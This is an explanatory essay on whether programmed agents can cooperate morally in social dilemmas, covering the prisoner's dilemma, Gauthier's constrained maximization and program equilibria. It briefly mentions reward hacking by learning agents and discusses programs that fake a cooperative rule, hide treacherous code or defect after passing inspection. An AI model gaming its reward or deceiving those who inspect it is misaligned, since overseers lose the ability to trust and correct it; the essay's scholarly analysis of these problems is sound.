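# Whether and how programmed agents can be built to cooperate morally in social dilemmas

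## Social dilemmas and the places where morality can be built in

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party gains by not cooperating or fears being the only one to cooperate. Overfishing and greenhouse gas emissions are the usual examples. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have written programs that play simplified versions of these dilemmas. They want to know whether a machine can cooperate in them, and whether its cooperation can rest on something like a moral principle and not just on a calculation of gain. The early programs were a few lines of hand-written rules. Later ones learned from rewards, and many recent ones are language models, which read a description of the game and answer with a move. In all of this work, cooperating means taking the action that benefits the group but leaves the agent itself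 worse off, and defecting means taking the action that benefits the agent but harms the group.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. Albert Tucker then supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in 2025, includes a version about swapping caps. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do.

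Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's cap at 3. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 3, and if both keep them, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, the giver ends up with 0 and the other with 4. In the matrix, Bill's payoff comes first.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Bill defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Rose defects, Bill gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Bill does not know what Rose will do, but defecting earns him one more point either way. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Rose can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. For this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not whether the other is rational.

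An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 to 4 by defecting. Neither are the outcomes where only one player cooperates, since the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who changes alone drops from 1 to 0. Yet a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Both players would be better off, but neither can bring about the change alone.

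Players don't have to be selfish to face a social dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the payoffs can stand for any goals, so two charities with different causes could face the same dilemma.

### More players, and different reasons to defect

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players starts with an endowment E and puts some amount c into a common pool. The organizer multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally, whoever paid in. A player's payoff is therefore

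E − c + (m/n) × (sum of all contributions).

With four players, an endowment of 10 and a multiplier of 2, everyone gets 20 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. A lone holdout among three full contributors keeps the 10 and collects a quarter of 60, for a total of 25, while the contributors get 15. Every unit that a player contributes brings back only half a unit to that player. In general, contributing is a losing move for the individual when m is smaller than n, and full contribution benefits everyone when m is greater than 1. (The encyclopedia entry prints wider bounds for m, which do not fit this formula: with four players and a multiplier of 6, contributing would simply pay.)

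The public goods game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in ways that matter for moral judgement. When one player holds out, the three contributors still end up with 15, more than the 10 they would have if nobody paid. In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploited cooperator gets 0, less than the 1 from mutual defection. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes milder free riding from "foul dealing", in which the defector leaves others worse off than if everyone had defected. The public goods game also allows partial contributions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of language models in both games, therefore had to recompute its scores with only full contributions counted as moral to compare the two games fairly.

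Two other games separate the motives for defecting that the prisoner's dilemma combines. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses "greed" when defecting on a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and "fear" when mutual defection gives a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures each motive as the difference between the two payoffs. The table below compares the games using Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, and its last column excludes randomized strategies.

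| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect on a cooperator | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greed (first row minus second) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fear (third row minus fourth) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Equilibria | both defect | one cooperates, one defects | both cooperate; both defect |

In chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Researchers also call it the snowdrift game or, when the story is about a chore that somebody has to do, the volunteer's dilemma. Greed is the only motive for defecting, because a player who is sure the other will defect does better to give way and get 1 than to crash and get 0. The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can hunt a hare alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is certain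 to stay, so the only motive for defecting is fear that the partner will leave.

Expecting the other player to cooperate therefore favors cooperation in the stag hunt and defection in chicken. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperation earns more when q is above one half. In chicken the two payoffs are swapped, so cooperation earns more only when q is below one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3q and defecting earns 1 + 3q. Defection earns one point more whatever q is, which helps explain why *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks the prisoner's dilemma as the hardest of the three games for cooperation. A program that cooperates in a stag hunt may only have predicted correctly that the other player was likely to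 cooperate.

These matrices leave a lot out. Real cooperation usually takes many small actions over time, and Leibo and colleagues wanted to model that. In their game Gathering, two agents on a grid collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. No single action counts as defection, so the researchers classified whole patterns of behaviour by how often an agent fired, then checked that the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma. They found the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma both in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, where agents hunt prey together. But some changes to the environment that encouraged cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other, so a result from the matrix may not hold in every situation with the same matrix. The matrix is also usually symmetric, though it need not be. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies the tests for greed and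 fear to each player's payoffs separately.

### What repetition changes

Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this was not evidence about a single round, because a long series of rounds is a different game, in which players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

The simplest way to do so is tit for tat, the rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It later won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Suppose a player faces a tit-for-tat partner and gives the next round a weight δ relative to the present one. The weight can be the probability that there will be a next round, or a discount for impatience. Compare two plans:

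- Keep cooperating. This earns 3 now and 3 in the next round, worth 3 + 3δ.
- Defect once, then go back to cooperating. This earns 4 now. In the next round the partner copies the defection while the player cooperates, which earns 0. The total is 4.

From the round after that, both plans earn 3 each time, so only these two rounds affect the comparison. Cooperating is better when 3 + 3δ > 4, or δ > 1/3. Defecting forever earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, against 3 in every round for cooperating, so the break-even point is again 1/3. The two thresholds coincide because 4 + 0 happens to equal 3 + 1. This threshold is low, since if δ is the chance of another round, a match at the threshold lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

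The result holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because no later round can reward or punish their choices. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Always defecting is still the best reply to a partner who always defects, and when δ is high enough, almost any frequency of mutual cooperation can be part of some equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players but doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

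### Cooperation that pays and cooperation that costs

A program that cooperates with tit for tat when δ is 0.9 may be doing so only to maximize its own total payoff. If so, it would defect in a single-round match.

A program may also cooperate out of reciprocity, returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Tit for tat does this literally, because its rule does not refer to payoffs. In long matches, a program that reciprocates makes the same moves as one that seeks profit, so an observer often cannot tell from the moves which kind of program is playing.

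An agent may also cooperate when defecting would bring it a higher payoff, even after all later consequences are counted. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treats only this as moral constraint. His "straightforward maximizer" always takes the action with the highest payoff to itself, while his "constrained maximizer" is disposed to cooperate with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would bring it more. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), both types can be expected to play tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in a last round against a constrained maximizer, only another constrained maximizer will cooperate.

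McClennen also describes a game in which self-interest alone produces cooperation that looks like constraint. Two players announce their moves and may revise them after seeing each other's announcement. A referee carries out the moves only when both players are content to leave them as they are. Neither player can get away with defecting alone, so a purely selfish player cooperates, and a constrained maximizer in this game "is simply an SM [straightforward maximizer] in a more effective guise".

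Reciprocity and constraint can overlap. David Hume imagined two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Once the second has helped with today's harvest, the first would spend a day's work helping back tomorrow and, if the two never deal again, gain nothing from it. A farmer who helps anyway is both returning a favour and forgoing a gain. A literal tit-for-tat program is harder to classify. It would also cooperate in the last round if its partner had cooperated in the round before, but only because its code cannot take account of the end of the match. The final-round test therefore separates Gauthier's two kinds of maximizer, but passing it does not by itself show that a program has weighed its options.

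### Where a designer can act

The standard textbook approach to building artificial agents is to maximize expected utility. Kuipers (2016) observes in *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* that in practice this usually means the agent's own reward. In social dilemmas, everyone does badly when agents pursue their own reward, so Kuipers argues that designers should choose another criterion for machines that act among people. Designers can intervene in four places.

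One place to build in morality is the decision rule. A programmer writes down when the program should cooperate, and anyone can read the rule. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, consider this openness the main strength of hand-written rules because it makes oversight easy. But nobody can foresee every case, and rules can conflict. They cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands motionless because a step in either direction would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws.

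The designer can instead let the agent learn its own rule and change the reward it learns from. Suppose the agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma is the sum of both players' payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating now scores 6 and defecting 4; against a defector, cooperating scores 4 and defecting 2, so cooperation is the dominant move. The game's payoffs haven't changed, though, and a defector still gets 4 while the agent gets 0. Such an agent is also hard to classify, because cooperating maximizes its reward but lowers its own payoff in the game by a point each time. Learning also creates a risk of reward hacking, in which the agent finds a way to score well that the designer never intended.

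Designers can try to shape a language model's moral behaviour through training or instructions. Training can use a moral reward, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), or principles written in ordinary language. It can also rely on people's ratings of the model's answers, with no stated principle. Tennant and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from fully hand-written to fully learned, and in 2023 they judged that most work sat near the two ends. They favour the middle, where people state the principle and the agent learns how to act on it. This seems a sensible way to keep the aim open to inspection, but it doesn't settle which principle to choose, a question they deliberately set aside.

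Finally, the designer can leave the agent alone and change the rules of the game. If every defection carries a fine of 2, the payoffs for defecting fall from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, while those for cooperating stay at 3 and 0. A selfish player now cooperates. Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who punishes cheats, changes the rules in this way, and so do grazing limits on a common pasture. This option is not on the line from written to learned morality, because it works on agents that have no morality.

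### Artificial morality as a research programme

Artificial morality, named on the model of artificial intelligence, is the attempt to build moral players and see how they fare. An encyclopedia entry, *Artificial Morality*, traces its philosophical roots to Hobbes and lists among its forerunners Asimov's laws of robotics and a 1965 sketch of "ethical robots" by Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics. According to the entry, the breakthrough was Axelrod's tournament, which assumed that a program can contain everything relevant about a player. The philosopher Peter Danielson gave the project its most ambitious form in a 1992 book, also called *Artificial Morality*. Axelrod's programs met repeatedly, but Danielson wanted cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, which standard game theory rules out for rational players. He sided with Gauthier and McClennen, who held that rational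 choice has room for moral constraint, and set out to test the idea by building the robots. Later authors such as Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms had the more modest aim of finding which norms could survive as equilibria.

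## The argument that it pays to be an agent that keeps agreements

The idea Danielson set out to test with robots comes from David Gauthier (1932–2023), a Canadian philosopher who was answering the Fool, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Fool accepts that people make agreements, but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Philosophers call this the compliance problem. Bill and Rose both have good reason to promise to hand over their caps, but promising doesn't change the payoffs. If Rose keeps her word, Bill still gets 4 by keeping his cap and only 3 by giving it up.

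According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Hobbes gave the Fool a political answer: people need a sovereign powerful enough to enforce their agreements. Gauthier wanted a moral answer. In *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that agents who start out caring only about their own goals would choose to become agents who keep fair agreements, even when nobody enforces those agreements and breaking them would benefit the agent. If he is right, a designer would have a selfish reason to build a program that keeps fair agreements.

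### From acts to dispositions

Gauthier starts from the usual assumption that a rational agent maximizes its expected utility, but he applies it to the choice of lasting dispositions as well as single acts. One disposition can yield more utility than another. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, makes explicit that this requires an agent to be able to change how it makes decisions.

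He compares two dispositions, those of the straightforward maximizer and the constrained maximizer. A constrained maximizer cooperates only if it expects the others to cooperate and the joint plan would lead to a nearly fair and nearly optimal result. When it expects the others to defect, it protects itself by acting just like a straightforward maximizer.

Which disposition has the higher payoff depends on who can see it. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers, and Bill can predict what others will do but they cannot tell what kind of agent he is. As a straightforward maximizer, he gets 4 from each constrained maximizer he meets and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + 3r. As a constrained maximizer, he gets 3 and 1, an average of 1 + 2r, so the Fool seems to be right that breaking agreements is more profitable.

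Gauthier objects that this calculation has constrained maximizers cooperating with someone who is about to defect on them, which they would do only by mistake. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out his objection step by step. If everyone can see everyone's disposition, Bill gets 1 from every partner as a straightforward maximizer but still averages 1 + 2r as a constrained maximizer. Each time he cooperates as a constrained maximizer, he gives up a point he could have taken by defecting, but he has that opportunity only because others were willing to cooperate with him. As McClennen puts it, a constrained maximizer gains from its opportunities to choose and not from the choices themselves.

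### Translucency and the condition for constraint to pay

People cannot see each other's dispositions this clearly. In reply to a critic who had noticed the problem, Gauthier assumed only that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public.

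To work out when constraint pays, Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being the exploited cooperator is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' and mutual defection u', with u'' the larger. He then needs three quantities:

- r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population;
- p, the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate;
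- q, the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will take it for a fellow and suffer exploitation.

Both kinds of agent can count on u' as a baseline. A constrained maximizer does better than this when it meets one of its own kind and they recognize each other, which happens with probability rp and adds u'' − u'. It does worse when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q and costs it the whole of u'. Its expected payoff is therefore

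u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer departs from the baseline only when it exploits someone. This happens with probability rq and adds 1 − u', so it expects

u' + rq(1 − u').

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger. Removing u' from both sides and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')],

which is the condition that Esmaeili quotes from Gauthier. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the cost of being exploited, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

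With the payoffs from the cap game, u'' is 3/4 and u' is 1/4, and the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nearly all | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 1/100 | 51 | about 1/50 |

Suppose constrained maximizers recognize each other 60% of the time and are exploited by straightforward maximizers 20% of the time, so p/q is 3. With the original points, if half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers average 1.5 points and straightforward maximizers average 1.3. If only a tenth is constrained, constrained maximizers do worse, averaging 0.94 points against 1.06 for straightforward maximizers.

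Gauthier's model leaves out the case where a constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and exploits it by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this case. With the payoffs used here, leaving it out makes Gauthier's argument look weaker if p stays the same, because a pair in which one exploits the other gets 4 and 0, an average of 2, whereas the model gives two constrained maximizers who fail to cooperate only 1 each.

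A partner might also notice a single decision rather than a disposition. In *Translucent Players* (2014), players who consider switching from their intended move allow for the chance that others will see the switch. Suppose Bill intends to cooperate and thinks Rose will do so with probability b. If he switched to defecting, she would notice and defect too with probability a. Cooperating earns him 3b on average and defecting 1 + 3b(1 − a), so cooperating is better when ab is above 1/3. If he is sure Rose intends to cooperate, he does better by cooperating whenever the chance of discovery is above 1/3. But Bill is still a straightforward maximizer, because he cooperates only while cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Gauthier's agent would cooperate even if Rose had already moved and could no longer react.

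### When the others are choosing too

So far the population's r has been fixed. If every agent chooses its disposition, r depends on all their choices. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, an agent's average payoff from each kind of partner is as follows.

| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 1.6 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt, because no agent gains by switching when all the others share its disposition. In a fully constrained population, switching to straightforward maximization lowers an agent's payoff from 2.2 to 1.6, and in a fully straightforward one, switching to constrained maximization lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The tipping point is a quarter, so an agent that expects fewer than a quarter of the others to be constrained does better by staying straightforward.

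Having agents choose dispositions instead of acts therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is one of two equilibria. This is progress, but it does not show that a rational agent must choose constraint. Franssen similarly objects that Gauthier's argument can be read as applying only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and that it fails as an account of strategic choice. Gauthier's own view later moved in this direction. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he decided in the 1990s that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

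Fairness is another source of instability. Gauthier distinguishes "broad" compliers, who accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal, from "narrow" compliers, who insist on a nearly fair share. He argues that only narrow compliance is rational, because broad compliers invite others to demand most of the gains. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman object that narrow compliers provide a public good. They discourage greed by turning down unfair offers, and broad compliers benefit without having to turn down such offers themselves.

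Koons illustrates this with a three-player game. When all three are narrow compliers, who insist on fairness, each gets 5, and a player who switches to broad compliance still gets 5. But if one of the others turns greedy, a narrow complier gets 2 and a broad complier gets 3. Broad compliance is never worse and sometimes better, so players have a steady incentive to abandon fairness. Koons's solution is for fair players to refuse to cooperate with broad compliers as well, and with anyone willing to deal with them. He defines this rule in stages because it would otherwise refer to itself. A player who switches to broad compliance alone then gets 0 instead of 5, which makes the fair arrangement stable. But in another stable outcome, two greedy players get 4 each and the third gets 1, so the result still depends on where the population starts.

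### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Suppose the conditions are all favorable and Bill has become a constrained maximizer for good reasons. Rose has already handed over her cap, and the two will never meet again. Gauthier argues that it is rational for Bill to hand over his, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that the act must be rational because the disposition is, and Smith (1991), in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*, also disputes this inference.

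Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions perfectly. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the second, who sensibly becomes disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's principle, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later revised the principle so that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.

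Parfit answers with a changed story in which ignoring threats saved the person's life some years ago. Acquiring the disposition therefore did them good overall, and the revised principle still requires them to die for a coconut. Gauthier could revise the principle again to count only whether the disposition is good to have now, but then he loses his case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits Bill while he is negotiating with Rose, but once she has handed over her cap, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to keep his own. Every version of the principle strong enough to make Bill keep his promise also seems to require some suicidal stubbornness, and I find no version in Gauthier's replies that avoids this.

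Parfit's other main case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while he is insane he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber has seen him take the drug and needs no further proof, so the burning achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view the burning is still rational, because it comes from a disposition that is good for the man to have at that moment.

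Gauthier defends his view by arguing that nobody can consistently endorse a policy and reject the actions it requires. He first made this argument in a debate about nuclear deterrence with the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts that leave the agent worse off are unwelcome side effects. Gauthier also argued that people are better off believing his theory. That would make the belief useful without making it true, and Gauthier grants that a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality.

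McClennen instead defends cooperation by describing a "resolute" agent, which adopts a plan and, when the time comes, prefers the action the plan calls for. The agent still ranks an outcome worth 4 above one worth 3 when it compares only outcomes, but its preferences among actions depend on the context, including what it has agreed to. It never acts against the preferences it has when it chooses, so McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call it constrained. He acknowledges that most theorists would regard such shifting preferences as irrational, but answers that in some situations they are useful and hence rational. Parfit's objection also applies to this inference from useful to rational, since it can be foolish to act on a preference that is useful to have.

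MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, proposes that agents change their aims instead. On this theory, it is rational to adopt a new aim when doing so serves the original one, and the agent can then maximize without constraint. Koons mentions the similar device of attaching an enormous loss of utility to breaking an agreement. Designers of learning agents do much the same when they change the reward.

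### Fixing a disposition and showing it

Doubts also remain about whether people can do what Gauthier asks. Heath (1996) observes in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that critics have been most sceptical of the idea that self-interested agents would adopt a disposition that binds their later choices, and that Gauthier never specifies a mechanism for doing so.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) attacks the claim that others can see an agent's disposition to cooperate, which game theorists call the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. He also cites experiments in which somewhat more than half of people cooperate in their first prisoner's dilemma, while in public goods games played repeatedly with new partners, about 90% end up contributing nothing. Binmore's explanation is that people start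 with habits from everyday life, where they meet again and can punish each other, and drop those habits as they learn the new game. This counts against a fixed disposition to cooperate, but it is weaker evidence against Gauthier's condition, because a constrained maximizer would also stop contributing among people it expected not to contribute.

Gauthier replies that agents should train themselves to detect insincerity, and that the real irrationality is neglecting this skill. Uzan-Milofsky describes such training as raising p while q stays constant. But deceivers can practise too. If a straightforward maximizer is as likely as a constrained one to be taken for constrained, p equals q and p/q is 1. The threshold in the cap game never falls below 1.5, so an agent would not benefit from adopting constraint, however many others had adopted it. Parfit had already made the same point informally,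 arguing that it is best to be an agent that appears trustworthy but isn't.

### When the agent is a program

Many of these difficulties shrink when someone designs the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as moves that a player makes. If Bill shows Rose that he intends to cooperate, she can still ask why he would carry out that intention once doing so no longer benefits him. A program's strategy, however, is an algorithm that defines what kind of player it is. The entry suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can form irrevocable "action protocols" instead of acting on whatever intention they have at the time.

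Writing the program supplies the mechanism that Heath found missing, provided that nobody can change the code afterwards. Letting other programs read the code answers much of Binmore's objection, because they don't have to judge character from a face. If inspection is perfect, p is 1 and q is 0. A program that keeps agreements then averages 1 + 2r, and one that doesn't averages 1. Even the first cooperative program in a population of defectors therefore loses nothing by keeping agreements.

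Parfit's objection still holds, but it matters less for programs. The designer chooses only which program to release, and that choice can maximize the designer's payoff in the ordinary way. The program then hands over the cap because its code requires it to, whether or not the act counts as rational. This applies only to a program that cannot rewrite its own rule. A program that reconsiders at every step whether its rule is worth following faces the same choice as Bill after Rose has handed over her cap.

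The designer still has to choose the program's rule, including which terms count as fair, and may gain by faking it. A designer could publish one program and run another, or swap the code after inspection, which would be an instance of Parfit's temporary trustworthiness. Suppose half the programs are honest and always recognize each other, while a fake passes inspection with probability q. An honest program's average payoff is 2 − q/2 and a fake's is 1 + 3q/2, so a fake does better if more than half of the fakes pass. Inspection can therefore be imperfect, but it has to cover the code that makes the move. The compliance problem now lies with the designer instead of the program, and if the designer's word isn't enough, somebody else has to make sure that the inspected code is the code that runs.

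Even perfect inspection helps only if the honest programs can exclude the others. In a two-player game, an honest program can do this by defecting against a dishonest one. Uzan-Milofsky asks how, and at what cost, anyone could keep a straightforward maximizer from using a road or a lighthouse, and argues that Gauthier has not achieved much if he merely replaces Hobbes's system of enforcement with one of exclusion. The four-player public goods game has the same problem, because three programs cannot withhold the pool from the fourth alone. If they detect from its code that it will not contribute, they can keep contributing and let it earn more than they do, or they can stop and leave everyone worse off.

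## Whether "cooperate with those who cooperate" is a coherent rule

An honest program can shut out a dishonest one only if it can predict what the other program will do. But the other program may have to predict what the honest one will do, and then each prediction depends on the other. Suppose Bill's program hands over his cap if and only if Rose's program hands over hers, and Rose's program follows the same rule. Both programs obey the rule if they both hand over the caps, but also if they both keep them. The rule only excludes outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects, so it doesn't determine what the two programs do. In the debate about Gauthier, philosophers call this the coherence problem.

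Running the programs doesn't answer the question. Bill's program simulates Rose's to predict what it will do. The simulated program simulates Bill's, which simulates Rose's again, and so on. Each simulation can't finish until the one inside it does, so none of them ever finishes. Some other pairs of rules have no consistent outcome at all. If Bill's program does whatever Rose's does, and Rose's does the opposite of whatever Bill's does, no pair of moves satisfies both rules.

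The difficulty is older than Gauthier's book. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson, 1988) quotes a 1967 *Scientific American* article about Nigel Howard's theory of conditional strategies. A player who responds to the other's move has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, match the move, or do the opposite. According to the article, if both players choose from these four, a referee cannot always work out the result, for instance when each player tries to match the other's move. Howard therefore gave one player these four strategies and the other sixteen, one for every way of replying to the four. This stops the regress but treats the players differently, and Danielson wanted a rule that both could use.

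### Signs of cooperation and inspected rules

The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested basing cooperation on some observable feature that tends to accompany a cooperative disposition. For example, Bill's program could cooperate with any program that carries a certain label, which it can check for without making a prediction. According to MacDonald's (1996) review of the debate, Holly Smith objected that a player can display the feature and defect anyway. Something like this seems to have happened in an early tournament. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled that many programs in the tournament looked for particular words in each other's code. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words and defected.

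Danielson's solution was to inspect the other player's decision rule without running it. He wrote it in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and called it "selfsame cooperation". In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
cooperates(al, X)     if  sc(X, al)
cooperates(betty, X)  if  sc(X, betty)

sc(I, J)  if  the code contains the rule
              "cooperates(I, J) if sc(J, I)"
```

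Al's program decides whether to cooperate with Betty by checking whether her code contains the rule "cooperate with Al if Al is committed in the same way". It does, so Al's program cooperates without ever evaluating the condition inside Betty's rule, and the regress doesn't start. Betty's program does the same with Al's code. Danielson remarks that a working program proves coherence by example.

Viminitz's *No Place to Hide* (1996) replies to both Campbell and Danielson. By MacDonald's account, Viminitz asks how one program can verify that another is fully transparent, since the other might show a cooperative rule while hiding a treacherous part. He thinks this can be ruled out if the programs have advance information about how much computing space their opponents have, or if that space is too small for deception. He thinks the second condition holds for people, because keeping up a false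 appearance of cooperativeness would take more mental effort than it is worth.

MacDonald answers that Danielson claimed only that agents can cooperate without looping if they are transparent. Danielson's programs also have no advance knowledge of each other, or any knowledge at all, since they are just a few lines of Prolog. They can rely on each other's code because the world they run in makes it impossible to falsify that code. MacDonald thinks people can almost always hide their intentions, whatever the size of their brains.

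MacDonald is right that the rule is coherent. Viminitz asks whether anyone can safely use it, and a rule can be coherent even if nobody dares to follow it. But his question becomes urgent once a designer wants to release a program with this rule outside an environment built for it.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Economists and computer scientists had meanwhile reached a similar idea. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code and returns a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described the simplest cooperative example:

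```
if the other program's text equals my text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Comparing two texts requires no prediction, so the program always halts. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing. The program needs access to its own text, but programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce their own source code.

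Text comparison can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs produced by some combination of strategies can be reached in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. In the cap game this minimum is 1. Suppose Bill's and Rose's programs each check the other for the agreed text and defect if they don't find it. If both find it, Bill's program always cooperates and Rose's cooperates half the time, so Bill averages 1.5 and Rose 3.5. The deal favors Rose, but it is stable because Bill would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

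The weakness of text comparison is that any difference leads to defection. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space and a program written as "if the texts differ, defect, else cooperate". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. If ten versions are equally common, a program meets its own version a tenth of the time and averages 1.2, barely more than it would get if everyone defected. A designer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but it would cover only the programs the designer had thought of.

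### Simulating the other program

Simulation avoids this problem, because it depends on what the other program does and not on how somebody wrote it. The difficulty is to make it stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, does so with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

```
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program on my text
    and copy its move
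```

When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − e. The chance that the chain is still running after n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With e at 0.1, a decision takes ten program runs on average, and only about one chain in 200 lasts more than fifty. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that simulated it copies this move, and so on back up the chain, so both players always cooperate.

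An unconditional defector can exploit the program only when it cooperates without looking. This happens with probability e and earns the defector 4. The rest of the time the program simulates the defector, sees it defect and defects too, leaving the defector with 1. The defector's average is

4e + (1 − e) = 1 + 3e.

A cooperator would get 3, so defecting gives a lower payoff while e is below 2/3. Defecting occasionally does too. If a player's program cooperates with probability c, the simulating program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c, and the player's average payoff is 1 + 3e + c(2 − 3e). This rises with c as long as e is below 2/3, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. The player's program can't be written to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

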